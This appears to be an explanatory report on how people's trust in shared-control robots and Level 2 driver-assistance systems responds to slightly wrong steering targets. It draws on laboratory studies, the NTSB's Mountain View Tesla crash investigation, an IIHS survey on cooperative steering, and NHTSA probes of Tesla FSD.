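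That suggests operators might forgive a cup that is always recorded 10 mm too far left, once they have learned to correct for it. They might be less forgiving of a learned reward that is harmless on one route and harmful on the next, as in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's examples, because the trouble would seem to them to come and go. Lee and See cite two studies for the comparison of small and large faults, and one of them, a 1996 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, calls for some caution. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated that experiment in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, they couldn't reproduce a different finding from it, about the order in which different kinds of trust develop.

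Trust also recovers slowly when people stop using the machine. An operator who switches to manual control can't see whether the automation has improved, which Lee and See suggest is one reason trust often fails to return fully. Shared control may have an advantage here because, at an assistance share of 0.1 or 0.2, the operator does most of the steering but still gets some evidence of where the assistance would move the arm.

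There is little direct evidence from people who steer together with a machine. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose autonomy became unreliable at different points. The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, as well as when and how often they switched between levels of autonomy. But their trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. If the same holds for shared control, an operator who is good at correcting a displaced goal might trust the arm more than its performance justifies.

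Most newer experiments on trust in shared control use correct assistance. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), 24 people traced a curve with a robot arm at low (0 and 0.2) and high (0.6 and 0.8) assistance shares. Trust and workload ratings differed significantly between low and high shares (p < 0.001), but pupil size and performance on a second task, the study's objective measures of mental load, did not. The machine's part of the blended command always followed the exact curve, so participants had no reason to distrust it. *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance* (2024) acknowledges the same limitation, suggesting that people may have trusted its robot because it was accurate and that imperfect behaviour still needs testing.

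Gentler assistance limits the damage a wrong goal can do, but it may also reduce trust. In *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective* (2018), drivers felt least disturbed by the weakest steering torque, at 18.0 points compared with 50.8 for the strongest, but they also trusted it least.

### Is nearly right assistance harder to judge?

A slightly wrong goal is arguably more dangerous than an obviously wrong one. If a robot arm headed for the wrong object, the operator would see it, trust the arm less and take over. If the arm were only slightly off, most attempts would succeed, so the operator would pay less attention and be less able to catch the error when it mattered.

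The trust formula from Bhat and colleagues' simulation can illustrate how unnoticed errors affect trust. As an invented example, suppose each failure counts three times as much as a success, and two robot arms each have the wrong goal in 20 of 100 attempts. If the operator notices all 20 of the first arm's errors, trust in it settles at 80 / (80 + 60), or 0.57. If the second arm's errors are so slight that the operator notices only 5, trust in it settles at 95 / (95 + 15), or 0.86. The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen, but a gap appears whenever people count an unnoticed error as a success.

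Research on monitoring supports the claim about attention. Lee and See report that people who had other tasks to do often missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people who only had to watch it caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots did no better, and the pattern also held when faults were rare. People became substantially better at detecting later failures after doing the task themselves for ten minutes. Failures also have worse consequences when people rely heavily on the automation. In *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), simulated drivers who relied more on haptic guidance strayed further from their lane when it cut out as they entered a curve.

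But these studies look at automation that fails or stops, and mostly at people who are watching, whereas someone who shares control is already steering. In Hofland's drawer experiment, people noticed a collision much sooner when they shared control than when the robot moved alone. Attention may therefore slip less in shared control, at least while the assistance share is low enough to leave the operator something to do. At a share of 1, many of Aronson and Short's players stopped aiming.

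A good reply to the whole argument is that errors too small to notice are usually too small to matter. If an arm stops 3 mm from the middle of a cup's handle and the fingers still close around it, trusting the arm is not a mistake. The tube experiment gives this some support, because people using guidance that was 7.5 mm off were still at least as fast as they were with no guidance.

The reply fails when small errors add up. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew didn't intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The reply also fails when the task suddenly requires more precision, as happened with the larger errors in the tube experiment once the tool entered the tube.

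A change of surroundings can have the same effect, and the search task shows how slowly trust might respond. Suppose the cautious person from the simulation works with the equal-weights robot in the quieter town. Successes and failures count equally, and the person starts with no trust or distrust. After 40 buildings, 28 recommendations have turned out well and 12 badly, so trust stands at 0.7. The two then move to the more dangerous town, where the robot's values are the same but its advice is wrong in 70% of buildings. Trust takes another 40 buildings to fall to 0.5, during which the person receives 28 more bad recommendations. People probably wouldn't be that slow, because the studies Lee and See review found that recent faults affect trust most. Even so, the person would learn that the robot's values were wrong only after its advice had got worse.

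## What deployed driver assistance shows

Millions of drivers already share steering with software that can aim at a slightly wrong target. Their cars have partial driving automation, which keeps the car centered in its lane and controls its speed and its distance from the car ahead, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

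Software trained on camera images finds the lane, and the car steers toward its centre. Staying in the lane is the right goal, but the software can get the lane's position wrong. The detected centre may be metres from the real one where a lane splits, two lanes merge or the paint has worn away.

Some driver assistance systems keep working while the driver steers, which fits the definition of shared control. Others switch off as soon as the driver turns the wheel firmly, which is closer to trading control.

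### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

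The driver, a 38-year-old software engineer, was on his way to work in the second lane from the left. The leftmost lane was about to branch off toward another highway. A gore, a long triangle of pavement that cars aren't supposed to enter, separated the two lanes. It was about 190 metres long and widened to 5.3 metres at the barrier.

The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of lane centring and adaptive cruise control. Autopilot turned the steering wheel 5.6° to the left, toward the gore, 5.9 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 170 metres from the barrier. Two seconds later, the car was completely inside the gore. The car in front had stayed in the lane, so the cruise control no longer detected anything ahead and began accelerating from 100 km/h toward the driver's setting of 121 km/h. The car hit the barrier at 114 km/h. The driver neither braked nor steered, and the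 car gave no collision warning because the system wasn't designed to detect that kind of barrier.

The car's heading was off by only about 1.5° on average over 170 metres, which put it about 4.5 metres to the left of where its lane would have taken it, judging by the widths of the lane and the gore. The line between the gore and the driver's lane was faded along the first half of the gore, while the line on the far side was easier to see. The software could have identified the far line as the left edge of the lane. The NTSB doesn't make this specific claim and attributes the error to the limitations of the vision software in general.

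The driver had experienced this error before. His family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered toward the gore many times. Four days before the crash, he wrote to the friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". In 15 days of logs from his morning commute, investigators found two similar events, apparently at the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds.

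A game was open on his phone on the day of the crash, and the phone's data traffic over the last 11.5 minutes was consistent with online play. Investigators couldn't tell whether he was holding the phone. The car detected no force from his hands on the wheel during the last six seconds. At that speed and behind another car, Autopilot gave its first hands-off warning only after three minutes, so no warning would have come in time to help him.

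His phone logged the game as active during his commute every day that week, including the morning he wrote to his friend. He seems to have known where Autopilot failed, which is a large part of calibrated trust, but this could help him only if he was watching when the car got there. The error may also have been hard to anticipate because, if the logs are complete, Autopilot kept to the lane on most mornings.

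The NTSB named two probable causes. Autopilot steered into the gore because of its limitations, and the driver didn't respond because the driver was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on the system. The board added that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring contributed to the crash. A crushable cushion normally protects cars from the barrier, but a Toyota Prius that entered the same gore 11 days earlier had destroyed the cushion. With a working cushion, the Tesla driver would most likely have survived, as the Prius driver did.

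The crash resembles Hofland's drawer experiment, in which people who only watched a robot were slow to notice that it had hit something. It also shows how much a driver's state can change the result of an error. This driver had previously corrected the same error with his hands on the wheel, in less time than he had available before the fatal crash.

### Lane centring that stays on or switches off

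Drivers may stay more involved if a car lets them make small steering corrections without switching off its assistance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, calls this cooperative steering. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 people who regularly used partial automation (*Design intent gets lost in translation*, 2024). About half owned Fords or Nissans, whose lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. The rest owned Teslas or General Motors (GM) cars, whose lane centring switched off when the driver steered, at least at the time of the study.

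Owners watched videos of a car like theirs driving with the assistance on, and said what they would do. In the first video, the road was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup and trailer travelling right beside the lane line, and in the third, the pickup swerved in and out of its lane beforehand. These are approximate averages for the two brands in each group:

| Situation | Would steer to one side: switches off | Would steer to one side: stays on | No hands on the wheel: switches off | No hands on the wheel: stays on |
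|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 14% | 22% | 8% | 8% |
| Pickup close to the line | 30% | 38% | 9% | 6% |
| Pickup that had swerved | 33% | 43% | 10% | 5% |

After adjusting for what people said they would do without assistance, Mueller and colleagues found that owners of cooperative systems were 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side. After a similar adjustment for how often people usually drove hands-free, these owners were 40% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel beside the pickup (p = 0.02), and 48% less likely when it had swerved (p = 0.002). On the clear road, the difference was not significant (p = 0.87).

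Most people in both groups said they would keep their hands on the wheel, and the groups differed by about three to five drivers in a hundred. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Mueller calls these differences "sizable", which they are in relative terms.

Most owners of all four brands believed that their system stayed on while they steered, which was false for Tesla and GM. If the design affected what owners intended to do, it did so without most of them knowing how their system differed from others. Another possible explanation is that the brands attract different kinds of drivers. On a clear road with no assistance, 27% to 29% of Ford and Nissan owners said they would steer to one side, compared with 16% to 19% of Tesla and GM owners. The adjustment accounts for that answer, but it can't remove every difference between the groups.

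The survey recorded what respondents intended to do, not how they drove. The danger in the videos came from another vehicle, and no video showed the assistance steering toward a wrong target. The results are therefore only indirectly relevant to such errors, in that they suggest which drivers would have their hands on the wheel when one occurred.

Lane centring can also stay on but resist the driver's steering. Some systems push back so hard that drivers complain about fighting them, and Mueller and colleagues couldn't test how this affects drivers' willingness to steer. Some manufacturers make the resistance strong at first and let it fade quickly as the driver keeps turning. In the laboratory comparison, haptic guidance, which pushes on the handle, worked better than input mixing when the learned goal was wrong, but that result doesn't show how hard a steering wheel should push.

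IIHS's *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* already includes the principle that lane centring should stay on when drivers adjust the wheel and encourage them to share the steering. This seems sensible, though a survey of intentions is only modest evidence for it.

Cooperative steering also can't do much for a driver whose hands are off the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, one of the cooperative systems in the survey, allows hands-free driving on some roads. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes two crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. In San Antonio, the NTSB found, as quoted by Collision Repair Mag, that the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and relied too much on the automation. In Philadelphia, it found alcohol impairment, probable phone use, a speed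 about 43 km/h over the limit, and overreliance on the automation. In both cases the car and driver failed to stop, so the crashes provide little evidence about the effects of wrong steering targets.

### How drivers change over weeks

Field studies can follow drivers for much longer than the hour or two that most laboratory experiments on shared control last, and they suggest that attention declines as drivers get used to the help. In a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged over the month. Once they were used to the lane centring, they were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

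When the assistance has a target that is only occasionally wrong, a driver might correct it easily in the first week and miss the error in the fifth, even if the software hasn't changed. Short experiments, in which people are new to the assistance and know that researchers are watching, may therefore underestimate the harm.

### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems choose targets in more complicated places than a highway lane. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, but Tesla classes it as Level 2, which leaves the driver responsible. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with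 23 injuries and no deaths.

Some of these reports describe a wrong steering target on a larger scale than at Mountain View. Eighteen complaints, two crash reports and two media reports allege that cars entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road. Others describe cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a through lane. Another group involves red lights, including several incidents at one junction in Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem.

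The investigation focuses on whether sudden manoeuvres leave drivers enough time to supervise, because in some cases the car appeared to move into an oncoming lane with little notice. By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, up from 44. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla to judge, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation was still open and was one of three into FSD.

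Another of the three investigations concerns fog, glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. NHTSA is examining whether FSD detects when its cameras' view is too poor and alerts the driver in time. A similar problem arose with robot arms, where software could assign a high probability to the wrong goal. In March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary stage (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026) and began an engineering analysis. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars and is required before the agency can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). According to the Electrek report, there were nine incidents, one of them fatal, and six more that might be related. The agency was still requesting data from Tesla in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

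Reports of fatal crashes continued through the autumn. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported a crash in New Jersey that killed a man. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases from federal filings. The public versions of these filings have key details blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars steered or braked toward a wrong target.

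### What crash records leave out

A crash that happens while driver assistance is engaged is not necessarily caused by it. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Crash records also omit most of the errors that drivers correct. Investigators found the two earlier events at Mountain View only because the driver later died and they searched his car's logs. If drivers usually steer back in time, the records will include few of the small errors but a high proportion of those that coincided with distraction. They can establish that a wrong target sometimes kills people outside the laboratory, but they can't be used to measure how often drivers correct for one or how much effort that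 takes.

Crash rates are also hard to interpret because people choose where to use assistance. Suppose drivers crash once per million kilometres on highways and four times per million in cities, with or without assistance. If they use assistance only on highways and split their unassisted driving equally between the two, the rates are 1 crash per million kilometres with assistance and 2.5 without it. Assistance would appear to prevent 60% of crashes even though it has no effect. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the distance driven with FSD on and off, which is needed to calculate crash rates but wouldn't account for where drivers use FSD.

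To measure how a slightly wrong target affects drivers, researchers would need to compare them with similar drivers on the same roads whose cars have a better target. A software update can approximate this comparison. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which one group drove before an update that improved lane centring and another drove after it. But the groups contained different people, only about ten in each, and the study examined attention rather than how well the cars kept to their lanes. A manufacturer could make a better comparison by sending an improved update to randomly chosen cars first, then counting how often drivers with and without it steer against the assistance at the same lane splits.
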